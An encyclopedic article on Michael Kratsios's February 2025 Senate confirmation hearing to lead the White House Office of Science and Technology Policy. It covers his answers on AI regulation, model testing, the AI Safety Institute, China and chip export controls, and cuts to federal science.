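# Michael Kratsios's February 2025 Senate confirmation hearing as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

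## The office, the nominee and American AI policy before the hearing

On 25 February 2025 the Senate commerce committee questioned Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's nominee to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP advises the president on science and technology and coordinates related policy across federal agencies. Kratsios had worked on artificial intelligence policy in Trump's first term, then spent almost four years as an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In his first five weeks back in office, Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI and asked for a new national plan, but nobody outside the White House knew what the plan would contain. Senators pressed Kratsios on AI regulation, model testing, competition with China and cuts to federal science. The Senate confirmed him a month later by 74 votes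 to 25, as Axios reported in *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025).

The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Nomination of Michael Kratsios, Nominee to Be Director* (2025), is the fullest source on the hearing. It contains the transcript, the questionnaire Kratsios completed beforehand and his written answers to later questions. Kratsios shared the session with Mark Meador, a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, so senators put some of their AI questions to Meador instead.

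### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the previous White House arrangements for science advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the section that follows it, the director advises the president, evaluates the federal effort in science and technology, assists with research budgets and helps the president coordinate research programmes. These duties do not give the director power to write binding rules for companies. OSTP can publish guidance, such as its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five non-binding principles for the design and use of automated systems.

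OSTP's role in the budget is also advisory. The Congressional Research Service (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, describes four steps. First, OSTP collects research priorities from the agencies and writes a joint memorandum on them with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies then draft their budgets with advice from OSTP and send them to OMB without OSTP reviewing them. Next, OSTP helps OMB check the drafts against the president's priorities. Finally, the president, the OMB director and the Cabinet decide, and Congress appropriates the money. If a senator asks OSTP's director to protect an agency's budget, the director can promise little more than to argue for it.

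OSTP does not hire or fire staff at other agencies. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Kratsios in writing about reports that the administration planned to dismiss recently hired AI experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. He replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that "OSTP does not have hiring power over government agencies." But Klobuchar had asked whether he would commit to opposing the dismissals, which an adviser can do without hiring power.

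The office is small. Congress gave it $7.96 million for the 2023 fiscal year, and many of its staff are on loan from agencies or are fellows paid by outside organizations. Its influence therefore depends heavily on the director's access to the president. This makes a second title, assistant to the president for science and technology, important. That post needs no Senate vote. Trump's first OSTP director did not hold it, but in 2025 Trump gave Kratsios both jobs. The executive branch has argued in the past that Congress cannot compel a president's close advisers to testify. The Congressional Research Service notes that congressional committees and the only court to address that claim directly have rejected it. Given that history, Kratsios's promise in his questionnaire to appear before committees when they reasonably asked has some value.

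### How the Senate confirms a director

Trump announced his choice of Kratsios on 22 December 2024, according to Seldon's *Senate Commerce Committee Hearing for Michael Kratsios' Nomination as OSTP Director Looms*, and formally nominated him on 22 January 2025. The nomination then followed the usual course, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (2025). The Senate refers a nomination to the committee that handles the subject. The nominee reports his career and finances to the committee; the commerce committee's questionnaire also covers publications, conflicts of interest and lawsuits. The committee then holds a public hearing, after which senators send written questions, known as questions for the record. The committee publishes these with the answers.

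After that the committee votes. It can report the nomination favourably, unfavourably or without recommendation, or it can do nothing, which is more common than an unfavourable report. A nomination that leaves committee goes on the Senate's calendar for a floor vote, where a simple majority is enough to end debate and to confirm the nominee.

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats in February 2025, so Democrats could not block Kratsios on their own, but they could try to get commitments from him. The Congressional Research Service lists extracting promises from nominees as one way senators influence policy through confirmation. Such promises are politically but not legally binding, and their value depends on how specific they are.

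### From Thiel Capital to the Pentagon

Kratsios, who was 38 at the hearing, earned a politics degree at Princeton and began his career in finance. He was compliance chief and then chief financial officer of Clarium Capital, a hedge fund. From 2014 he was chief of staff and a principal at Thiel Capital, an investment firm owned by Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir. He joined OSTP in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer of the United States. In 2019 the Senate confirmed him by unanimous consent as chief technology officer, the OSTP post that leads on technology policy.

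His best-known work on AI dates from just before that promotion. On 11 February 2019 Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which launched the American AI Initiative. Trump told agencies to give priority to AI research, to open government data and computing resources to researchers, and to train workers. NIST was to plan federal work on technical standards, and OMB was to write guidance for agencies that might regulate AI. In the final guidance, from November 2020, OMB told regulators to weigh an application's risks against its benefits and to avoid rules that needlessly held back innovation. Congress wrote much of the initiative into law in 2020.

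Kratsios told the committee in 2025 that his budget priorities had led the government to double its research spending on AI and quantum science. Two years earlier, he had said only that the first Trump administration "committed to doubling" its AI research spending.

In 2020 Trump also made him acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, the Pentagon's research chief. Kratsios put the research budget he oversaw there at $60 billion, while Seldon put it at $106 billion. He joined Scale AI in March 2021.

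### His advice to Congress in 2023

On 18 October 2023, Kratsios, then Scale's managing director, testified before two subcommittees of the House science committee about managing the risks of AI. That testimony is the best baseline for his 2025 answers because it was lengthy and he gave it while out of office.

In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Kratsios (2023) wanted AI regulated by use and by sector rather than as a single thing, with stricter testing for riskier uses. For example, he thought the Food and Drug Administration should examine an AI system for medical diagnosis far more strictly than anyone examines a film recommender. He also thought Congress should make sure agencies carried out existing law before it added more, citing a Stanford study which found that agencies had implemented less than 40 per cent of 45 legal requirements on AI, most of them from the Trump years.

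Kratsios still saw value in AI safety work. He praised the Biden administration's support for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and he called testing standards "a technical work in progress" that industry, government and universities had to develop together. He also proposed that the Department of Energy handle federal work on "assessing frontier risk", meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. The department's national laboratories have supercomputers and scientists from many disciplines.

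His employer, Scale, had a stake in this, because a policy "rooted in high quality testing and evaluation" would probably have brought it business. Kratsios told the subcommittees that Scale fine-tuned, red-teamed or evaluated nearly all of the leading large language models. In the same testimony he praised a public red-teaming event for which Scale had built the platform. But his position also fitted the 2020 guidance from his own time in government, so it was not just a way to promote Scale.

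In his 2025 questionnaire, the committee asked Kratsios about any activity in the past ten years meant to influence legislation or public policy, directly or indirectly. He wrote "None", although he had urged Congress in this testimony to fund a national AI research facility and had listed the testimony elsewhere on the form. Perhaps he took the question to be about lobbying for clients, which its wording partly suggests.

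### Scale AI and the conflict of interest

Kratsios told the committee that he held shares and options in Scale, along with bitcoin and ethereum, and that he would sell all of them if confirmed. The financial disclosure he filed as nominee, reproduced in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, lists vested Scale options worth between $1 million and $5 million, Scale shares in the same range, and $751,000 in salary and bonus. Someone advising the president on AI could affect the value of such holdings. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report (OGE Form 278e)* (2026) lists no Scale shares or options and neither cryptocurrency, which is consistent with his promise. The filings do not give a date for the sale of his Scale holdings.

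Kratsios's paperwork gives conflicting dates for his departure from Scale. He listed the job as 2021 to 2025 in the questionnaire's employment section, but wrote twice in its section on conflicts that he had left on 17 January 2024. A note in his financial disclosure gives 17 January 2021, two months before he started. The right date is almost certainly 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. Both disclosures list the job as running from March 2021 to January 2025, and he declared $21,953 in Scale pay in the 2026 report, about what he would have earned for a few weeks' work in January 2025.

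Scale's treatment of its workers was the harder subject. The company relies on large numbers of contractors, whom it calls contributors and others call taskers, to label data and to write and rate answers for AI models. Kratsios disclosed that he was a defendant in a proposed class action that workers had filed on 10 December 2024 against a former employer over their status as independent contractors under California law. He did not name the employer, but the date and subject match a suit against Scale that Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed in San Francisco. McKinney alleged that Scale misclassified and underpaid its workers. He also alleged that it gave them too little time to write safe responses to prompts about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for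 wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports the allegation that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse pay when a task ran over its time limit. Scale later settled for $12.5 million, according to the law firm King & Siegel's article *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, raised the matter in her written questions. She cited a *Washington Post* investigation of Scale's operations in the Philippines, a lawsuit over disturbing images that workers had to view, and complaints several whistleblowers had made to her office. She asked what Kratsios had done to ensure that workers were paid fairly and kept safe from traumatic material, and how sending the work to countries with weak labour protections fit with American leadership in AI.

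He answered each question in nearly the same words, saying he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with taskers. When she asked about future standards for the AI workforce, he said he was committed to policies that protect workers but did not name any.

The reply may well be true, since a managing director need not run every division, but it is narrower than the account Kratsios gave of his qualifications. There he wrote that he had been part of the team that took Scale to a valuation of nearly $14 billion, and that his role had involved "overseeing complex operational and strategic decisions". Cantwell had described contract data work as a core part of the company's business. Her questions did not establish what he had known about that work, and he did not volunteer the information.

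### The five weeks before the hearing

President Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023, twelve days after Kratsios's House testimony. Among other things, the order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Three days later Trump signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and called for AI systems free from what Trump termed ideological bias. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order also gave Trump's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser on AI and crypto (David Sacks) and his national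 security adviser 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. About a month of that time had passed when Kratsios, who was expected to help write the plan, came before the committee.

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. It had trained that model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Some people concluded that the export controls had failed, others that they needed tightening. Akin Gump's *Kratsios and Meador Confirmation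 Hearing Focuses on AI, Spectrum and Big Tech* (2025) records that senators of both parties raised China's progress at the hearing.

Vice President JD Vance publicly set out the new policy on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He told European governments not to tighten their rules on American technology companies, and said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

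All this left the future of the AI Safety Institute in doubt. The Biden administration had announced the institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST; Kratsios had suggested the Energy Department two weeks earlier. The institute tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and worked on testing methods. Companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could not block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release, and that autumn it tested models from both companies with its British counterpart.

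Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for much of the institute's work but did not close it, because the Commerce Department had set it up separately. No statute protected it, and Cantwell's bill in the previous Congress to establish it in law had not passed. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and the dismissals that Klobuchar asked about threatened NIST's newest AI staff. By the morning of the hearing, the administration had not said whether it would keep the institute, change its role or close it.

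## What he said about regulation, model testing and AI safety

Kratsios made his fullest case for deregulation in a questionnaire answer about the main challenges facing OSTP, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025). One challenge, he wrote, was making sure that all Americans benefited from new technology. He argued that in certain areas "a deregulatory agenda will be necessary" to remove barriers to innovation, and that this would also encourage the testing and evaluation of new technologies. He expected testing and "responsible oversight" to build public trust and speed up adoption.

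When Kratsios spoke of testing, he probably meant trials, such as a company flying a new drone to see how it performs. Removing rules makes trials easier, but it does not by itself make anyone check whether a product is safe enough to use, which is the other meaning of "testing". At the hearing he told Cantwell that military bases had been useful places to test 5G equipment, partly because approvals were easier to get there. He also wrote to Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, that he supported "sandbox-style" programmes, which give companies room to try out new technology, because they remove barriers to testing. He did not say what responsible oversight would involve.

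### A federal law, but a light one

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Kratsios how government could help the United States lead in AI and other new technologies. Kratsios listed research, regulation, workforce programmes and work with allies. Nextgov's *OSTP director nominee promises to center 'American leadership' in emerging tech work* (2025) identified the same four parts of a strategy in one of his earlier answers. On regulation, he said he usually thought of the government's job as "removing barriers to innovation". He had earlier told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that the country needed a regulatory environment in which its AI companies could grow and succeed. He did not name any rule he would add or any AI rule he would remove.

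Moreno first asked whether California should decide which cars people in Ohio could buy, and Kratsios said he did not know that policy area well. Moreno then asked whether it made sense for the federal government to set one standard for the whole country. Kratsios agreed and gave privacy as an example. He said that because Congress had failed to pass a federal privacy law, the states had created a "patchwork" that served neither industry nor consumers well. He also agreed that regulatory certainty encourages investment.

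Neither man mentioned state laws on AI, though the same argument could easily apply to them. Kratsios blamed the patchwork on the lack of a federal law, which is an argument for passing one. How much protection people would have depends on what that law requires and whether it preempts, or overrides, state law. Kratsios addressed neither point. Cruz returned to the issue in September 2025 with a framework that could preempt state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025) records that Kratsios was willing to work with him on a related bill.

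In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate's Republican leader, asked Kratsios to commit to working on a "light-touch, pro-innovation legislative framework" for AI. Kratsios said yes, and added that the framework should secure both American leadership and public trust. Asked how he would approach AI regulation in general, he promised "a balanced approach" that protected consumers and left room for innovation. Thune put the same two questions to Meador, the trade commission nominee, who also agreed to work on the framework. On the general approach, Meador endorsed the principles of Vance's Paris speech, which Kratsios had not done in his reply.

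He gave other Republicans more detail about the regulation he favoured. He told Jerry Moran of Kansas that rules should be "risk-based, flexible, and technology-neutral", repeating Moran's words, and that the United States should work with allies to prevent regulatory fragmentation abroad. He promised Dan Sullivan of Alaska a risk-based approach that differed by use and by sector. He had told the House something similar in 2023.

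In 2023, Kratsios had given medical diagnosis as an example of an AI use that deserved strict testing. At the hearing, Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked him what role AI should have in health care and what guardrails it needed. He talked about drug discovery and running hospitals but did not mention guardrails. Baldwin had only seconds left and had invited him to reply in writing, but the published record has no written answer to her.

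### Cruz and the "Trojan horse"

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, was the first to ask about AI. He said the first Trump administration had stressed NIST's role in developing basic measurement standards, but the Biden administration had then misused powers from a 2020 AI law to write standards for evaluating "supposed" risks such as bias and misinformation. He said testing standards had become "a Trojan horse for progressive social policies". He asked how Biden's officials had departed from the strategy Kratsios put in place, and how the new administration would build on it.

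Kratsios did not answer the first half of the question. He said he looked forward to working on the AI Action Plan, and that a national strategy should give each agency a role that fits its mission. He said NIST had a long bipartisan history of measurement science and should focus its AI work there, which would mean developing reliable ways to measure the abilities and flaws of AI models.

Cruz could take Kratsios's answer as agreement that NIST had strayed, and a Democrat could take it as a defence of NIST's place in AI policy when the agency's future role was uncertain. Akin Gump noted that Kratsios gave little detail in reply to Cruz's criticism, and Nextgov quoted his remarks about agency missions without mentioning NIST.

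The answer also leaves Cruz's complaint unresolved, because NIST can measure bias, for example by comparing how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes with different groups of people. An official could have given the same answer whether he wanted NIST to stop studying bias or to study it more rigorously. In his written questions, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, described NIST's long-running test of facial recognition systems as a tool for understanding bias as well as performance. He asked Kratsios to commit to keeping the programme and its independence. Kratsios replied that he looked forward to learning more about NIST's current programmes.

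### Rosen and minimum security requirements

Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former computer programmer, asked how Kratsios would work with companies to make sure American models met minimum security requirements, and how Congress should treat models from hostile countries. She was worried that DeepSeek and similar platforms could extract sensitive data from users. She said flaws in DeepSeek's code could spread to other products because its model was open. She also cited reports that the company had accidentally left users' chat histories in databases that anyone could access.

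Kratsios called Rosen's points excellent and said many were technical. He said one of the most important things the government could do was support the measurement science needed to test and evaluate models, and that NIST was a good place for it. He recalled that the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic had told the Senate about two years earlier that methods for evaluating models did not exist. Once NIST had worked out how to measure models, he said, they could "be tested for all the variety of things" Rosen had raised.

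There is a good argument in this, because if nobody can reliably measure whether a model is secure, a legal minimum may reward companies for passing a poor test. But Rosen had asked about requirements, and Kratsios did not say whether there should be any. Akin Gump wrote that the evaluation standards Kratsios described could lead to security-related requirements, but he did not say so himself.

His answer also fits only some of her examples. An exposed database is a failure in how a company stores data, so even the most thorough evaluation of the model would not have revealed it. Ordinary security rules, which do not depend on advances in measuring AI, might have revealed it. Kratsios did not answer the question about models from hostile countries, and Rosen, who was almost out of time, moved on to staff cuts.

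### Peters and the meaning of "high impact"

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked whether Kratsios still agreed with Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI. The order required agencies to publish lists of their AI uses and, as Peters described it, to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

Kratsios said the lists were very important and that the Biden administration had been right to continue them, or at least that continuing them was valuable to the public. He suggested it might help to pick out the "high impact" uses, because AI was spreading so widely that complete lists would soon fill up with trivial entries, such as an assistant in a web browser. Peters asked if he meant levels of risk, since an autonomous lethal weapon is very different from software that predicts when a truck needs repair. Kratsios first said yes, then said that for these lists "impact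 is probably a better cut than risk". He wanted to know how much difference an application made to the services an agency provides.

Peters asked in a written follow-up how to tell what counts as high impact. Kratsios suggested that an agency consider the scale of the problem, including how many people or resources it affects, and the size of the benefit. He also suggested considering whether the project is feasible with the resources available and fits the agency's mission and national priorities.

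None of these criteria covers what happens if the system goes wrong. A chatbot that answers millions of routine tax questions would rank high, while a program that a single prison uses to advise on parole might rank low because it affects few people, even though a mistake could keep someone in prison for years longer. A list based on these criteria would help officials find their most useful projects but would be a poor guide to the dangerous ones.

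This is hard to reconcile with the risk-based approach he promised Moran and Sullivan. He limited his remark to the lists, so he may have meant to use risk when regulating companies and impact when reporting on government. Even so, the public needs to know about risky government uses at least as much as about beneficial ones.

In written questions, Markey cited reports that officials were developing AI tools to decide which programmes to cut and which federal workers to dismiss. He asked Kratsios, who had expressed support for disclosure, to commit to disclosing information about the tools. Kratsios did not make the commitment. He wrote that he was not familiar with the reports and looked forward to learning more.

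### What his support for testing commits him to

Kratsios gave his clearest answer on advanced AI to Senator Cantwell, who asked whether he supported "the development of standards and testing for the most advanced AI models". She had introduced a bill to promote this work in the previous Congress. In the Democratic questions published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he replied, "Yes, in general I support a framework that provides standards and testing", so long as it did not impose excessive regulatory burdens.

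If NIST developed a reliable test of how much a model can help someone break into computer networks, a company could still decline to run it, or could get an alarming result and release the model anyway. To prevent this, someone has to decide which companies must test, when, and what result should delay or stop a release. Kratsios supported developing such tests and, in general, using them. He did not say that testing should be compulsory or that a bad result should have consequences. The condition about excessive burdens would also let him oppose almost any particular requirement while keeping his word to Cantwell.

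Kratsios's support for the measurement work itself looks genuine. When Sullivan asked which areas of AI research should have priority, Kratsios's only example was the measurement science behind testing large language models, which nobody had suggested to him. His answer also matches his 2023 testimony.

In a written answer to John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, Kratsios explained what he planned to do with the results. He wrote that people would not adopt AI systems they did not trust, so he would seek additional technical standards and issue "non-regulatory guidance". Companies can ignore both, and OSTP cannot bind them, but its director can advise the president to ask Congress for a law. Kratsios did not say under what conditions he would do so.

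Hickenlooper also asked how AI could be both innovative and secure when the administration was so keen to remove regulatory barriers. Kratsios replied that he saw no "inherent tradeoff" between the two, and that the administration would keep the security standards AI systems needed. This is reasonable as a general claim, since customers avoid products they consider unsafe, but it is less helpful in a particular case. If a company delays a model's release by two months to test it further, a rival may release one first. Kratsios's answer did not indicate whether testing or speed should take priority then.

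Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Kratsios to commit to prioritising public safety and consumer protection in AI adoption. Kratsios called these "important considerations" and said he would support efforts to assess how to include them in policies that further innovation and growth, but he did not commit to prioritising them.

Small differences in wording between these answers probably mean little. Klobuchar and Schatz both asked how he would build on his earlier work on standards, and he gave them almost the same paragraph, but only Klobuchar's says that standards are useful "when not overly burdensome". She had mentioned her bill with Thune to improve testing of AI used in decisions about critical infrastructure, so the phrase could hint at resistance to it. Haste would explain the difference just as well, because senators had until the end of Thursday 27 February to send questions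 and the nominees had to reply by Monday 3 March.

### Bias and the deferral to the AI Action Plan

Kratsios used the same sentence in 12 of his replies to Markey's 21 questions, saying that the president had directed the OSTP director and the national security adviser to develop an AI Action Plan. He used it for questions about technical standards, AI's environmental effects and facial recognition. He also used it when Markey asked whether biased and discriminatory AI was a problem, a question about his opinion that did not depend on any plan.

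Two of Markey's questions came closest to asking whether companies must test their systems. He asked whether companies had an obligation to check an algorithm for discrimination before using it, and whether they had one to keep monitoring it afterwards. Kratsios neither accepted nor denied an obligation. He replied to both questions that testing and evaluation were "key components of any AI strategy" and that the Action Plan would probably address the issue.

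Markey also asked whether Kratsios supported OSTP's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and how he would use it. Kratsios said he looked forward to learning more about OSTP's previous work. It is hard to believe he had no view, since OSTP had published the blueprint about a year before he testified to the House on how to govern AI.

Kratsios avoided telling senators what he would argue for by referring them to the plan. A nominee has a fair reason not to announce the contents of a plan that several officials are still writing, but he expected to be one of those officials, and the senators were asking about his own views.

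He was more forthcoming with Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, who asked in writing whether AI systems were biased. He replied that they can produce "inconsistent results" because of flaws in their design or unrepresentative training data, and that engineers should make sure a system suits its use. Unrepresentative data is a standard explanation for bias, so he accepted much of her point without calling the systems biased. However, he treated it as a problem for engineers and did not answer her second question, whether he would devote OSTP's attention and resources to it.

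### What senators did not ask

No senator mentioned the AI Safety Institute by name during the hearing, although its future was in doubt. Two Republicans named it in writing. Tim Sheehy of Montana asked whether Congress should make it an independent arbiter that examined American and foreign models for security threats, political bias and censorship, and also have it promote exports. He then asked for Kratsios's overall vision for the institute. Kratsios gave nearly the same answer to both questions, saying he would work with the Commerce Department to assess the institute and "help chart the best path forward". The phrase suggests that the institute would continue, but does not rule out making it much smaller or changing its mission.

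Sullivan objected that Vice President Kamala Harris, at the institute's unveiling in London, had tried to stretch the term "existential threat" to cover bias, discrimination and disinformation. He did not ask Kratsios whether AI posed an existential threat in the narrower sense, and Kratsios did not bring it up.

Nobody asked Kratsios, aloud or in writing, about the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Peters came closest when he mentioned an autonomous weapon, but he used it only to illustrate different levels of risk. Nobody asked whether the reporting requirements in Biden's order should return, either.

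Luján asked Kratsios whether the Energy Department's national laboratories had a role in using AI to assess national security risks, and Kratsios said they already did this and should continue. His answer was about using AI to study other dangers, not the dangers of AI itself, and he did not repeat his 2023 proposal that the department assess "frontier risk".

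## What he said about China, chips and federal research

In his opening statement, Kratsios said that whoever leads in "AI, quantum, nuclear, and other critical and emerging technologies" will shape the future global order. He called China America's "preeminent geopolitical rival" and its "most formidable technological and scientific competitor", and cited Chinese progress in nuclear fusion, quantum technology and autonomous systems. He did not mention DeepSeek, although its R1 model had shaken the stock market four weeks earlier. He said the way to stay ahead was to "double down" on a free-market approach to science that combined the strengths of government, industry and universities.

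No senator disputed the claim about the global order, and Kratsios did not argue for it, even when John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked what it would mean for national security if China led in these technologies. Kratsios instead talked about how the United States could lead. Three days later, *Peddling 'China anxiety' won't solve US technological challenges* (2025), an opinion piece in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called Kratsios a central figure in escalating the technology conflict during Trump's first term.

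### "Promote and protect"

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, called DeepSeek a wake-up call. He did not believe the company had built its model for $6 million, but he thought the release had shattered assumptions about the size of the American lead. He asked Kratsios to name the biggest obstacle to staying ahead.

Kratsios described a "promote and protect strategy", which means funding American research and helping to turn it into products, while denying rivals key inputs such as advanced chips, mainly through export controls. If the government restricts chip sales but does not enforce the rules, buyers in China still get the chips, and "you are not actually protecting well". If it funds research but does not direct the money to the biggest and hardest problems, the field does not advance. "I think the strategy is there," he said, so the task was to execute it.

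This explanation only partly fits DeepSeek. If DeepSeek used only chips that complied with the controls, better enforcement would not have stopped it, and officials would have had to tighten the rule. Finer (2026), a former deputy national security adviser to President Biden, told a House committee that export controls need "relentless vigilance, iterative adjustment". Kratsios addressed vigilance but did not discuss adjusting the controls. He also did not explain how to improve enforcement, which is the Commerce Department's job, not OSTP's.

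In April 2025, after taking office, he called for "strict and simple" controls and rules requiring sellers to know who their customers are, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In May he said allies should be able to buy American chips and advanced models, but China and Russia should not be able to build on them, according to Nextgov's *Inside OSTP's 'promote' and 'protect' science and tech strategy* (2025).

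Kratsios had taken a hard line on China before his nomination. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, who introduced him, credited him with research showing that state and local governments were still buying banned Chinese technology. Kratsios's questionnaire lists a 2023 article on the US-China science and technology agreement, titled "End The STA: Stop Helping China Steal". His written answers to Moran were much milder. Asked about Chinese programmes that recruit American academics, he wrote that they "may pose serious risks" and that he would work to ensure transparency under existing rules. He promised a balanced approach to foreign money in universities, without "excessive burdens on legitimate research", and did not propose a new rule on either issue.

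### Making American AI the world's default

Kratsios told Young that he wanted to work with like-minded countries so that American AI "becomes a default AI of the world". In written questions, Sullivan pointed out that Chinese state financing had helped Huawei put its equipment into telephone networks around the world. He expected China to do the same with language models, which foreign governments might then use to run tax, health and benefits services. A government that has built its services around one country's models may find it expensive to switch. Kratsios replied that he would work with development agencies on a strategy for exporting important American technology, but gave no details.

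Keeping advanced chips from China can conflict with promoting American technology abroad. The more widely American companies sell these chips, the more opportunities there are to resell them to China, but if they sell too few, other countries have a reason to buy Chinese ones. Kratsios did not discuss this conflict at the hearing. Nextgov's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security* (2025) reports that in July he said controls should cover the "highest end of semiconductors" while the rest of the world used American technology. That statement does not specify how good a chip must be to count as the highest end, which was the point at issue when the administration later approved chip sales to China.

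Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about China's push to influence international technical standards. Companies gain an advantage when a standard matches what they already make. Kratsios agreed that the United States should set the standards. He noted that Trump had ordered NIST in 2019 to lead this work for AI, and he wanted the same for quantum technology.

He also told Curtis that the military and intelligence agencies should apply large language models to their most important missions, and that it would be "a shame" to lead in AI without "fielding" it to support soldiers. He did not say how the Pentagon should check that such models were reliable enough.

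Kratsios told Klobuchar that the country had to be able to produce high-end chips. But when Young, who had co-led the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, asked him to commit to honouring the government's existing agreements with chipmakers, he deferred to the commerce secretary. He promised only to work with the secretary on bringing production back and supporting research into chip design.

### Free markets and government money

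Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the country was spending enough on basic science. Kratsios said federal research funding had generally grown since the 1950s, but private funding had grown so much that the government's share had fallen from more than half. He thought this was good for the country. His figure covered all research and development, including the work companies do to bring products to market, while Kim had asked only about basic research. Kim put the government's share of basic research funding at about 40 per cent and the private sector's at 37, and said China was increasing its spending at double-digit rates.

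Kratsios answered by criticizing Chinese planning. He said an authoritarian state spends too much on the wrong things and too little on the right ones because officials think they can "be God for the day". He credited the free market for America's lead in chips and algorithms.

Kim replied that government money had supported much of what Kratsios had praised in his opening statement: splitting the atom, the moon landing, the transistor and the microchip. Kim was plainly right about the atomic bomb and the moon landing, which were government projects. Private companies invented the transistor (at AT&T's Bell Labs) and the microchip, but the military and the space programme bought most of the early microchips, which helped manufacturers to bring down the price. Kim had allowed for this by mentioning government purchases as well as research funding.

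Kratsios's criticism of planners is also in tension with his own strategy. Directing federal money to "the biggest and hardest problems" requires someone in government to decide which problems those are. He had told Moreno that the government should fund early research that companies have no incentive to pay for, and markets give little guidance on which of that research to choose. Officials still have to choose, though they can do so with more humility than a central planner, for example by letting scientists review each other's proposals.

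### The reported cut to the National Science Foundation

Democrats accepted that the United States was in a race with China and argued that the administration was about to lose it by cutting science. Their main example was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities. Cantwell said the administration "has said" it planned to cut the agency's budget by two-thirds. This was an overstatement, because the figure came from an anonymous source who told the news site Ars Technica that the White House might propose cutting the budget from $9 billion to as little as $3 billion. Ambrose (2025), in *Science Agencies Brace for Mass Layoffs*, could not confirm this, but noted that Russell Vought, the new director of the Office of Management and Budget, had run a think tank that in 2022 proposed cutting the budget to just under $4 billion.

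Baldwin asked whether such a cut would be wise. Kratsios said he would defer to the president and OMB on the total, and that how agencies spent the money mattered more. When she asked whether he would rule out a 66 per cent cut, he deferred again. Cantwell said she did not want to hear supportive words now and learn later that he had told the White House to "take a meat cleaver to NSF". Kratsios promised to bring scientific and technological advice to the discussion. She told him he sounded "more like a politician than a science guy".

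Cantwell followed up in writing, asking whether cutting the foundation by two-thirds would help American leadership. Kratsios answered that the administration had not yet made a budget request. When she asked whether he would protect the agency from indiscriminate cuts, he wrote that it had "received record funding" while he was chief technology officer. Congress deserves much of the credit for that funding because, as Ambrose notes, it rejected the steep cuts to science agencies that Trump proposed in his first term.

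Kratsios has a point that the total is not all that matters, since NSF pays for many kinds of research and a government could cut some of them without touching AI. But after a two-thirds cut, each remaining dollar would have to produce three times as much to achieve the same results. It is also hard to know in advance which research AI will need. Sullivan, a Republican, noted in a written question that today's systems rest on decades of federally supported academic work, and he asked about mathematics, chemistry and physics as well as computing. The reports turned out to be roughly accurate. In May 2025 the White House requested a cut of nearly 57 per cent (Hiar, 2025, *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades*), while maintaining AI and quantum research (Zimmer, Broad and colleagues, 2025).

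### The firings at science agencies

A week before the hearing, NSF dismissed about a tenth of its staff. Its corrected count, reported by FedScoop, was 170 people, of whom 86 were probationary employees and 84 were experts on appointments of a year or less. Probationary employees are usually new to their posts, and agencies can remove them more easily than other staff.

Blunt Rochester had Kratsios reaffirm his 2019 statement that workforce development must be at the heart of everything OSTP does. She then asked whether mass firings of scientists and engineers worried him, and whether the country risked losing ground to China. He said it was "natural and common sense" for a new administration to assess "the team that you have on the field". He added that the cuts ran across all agencies and were not aimed at science.

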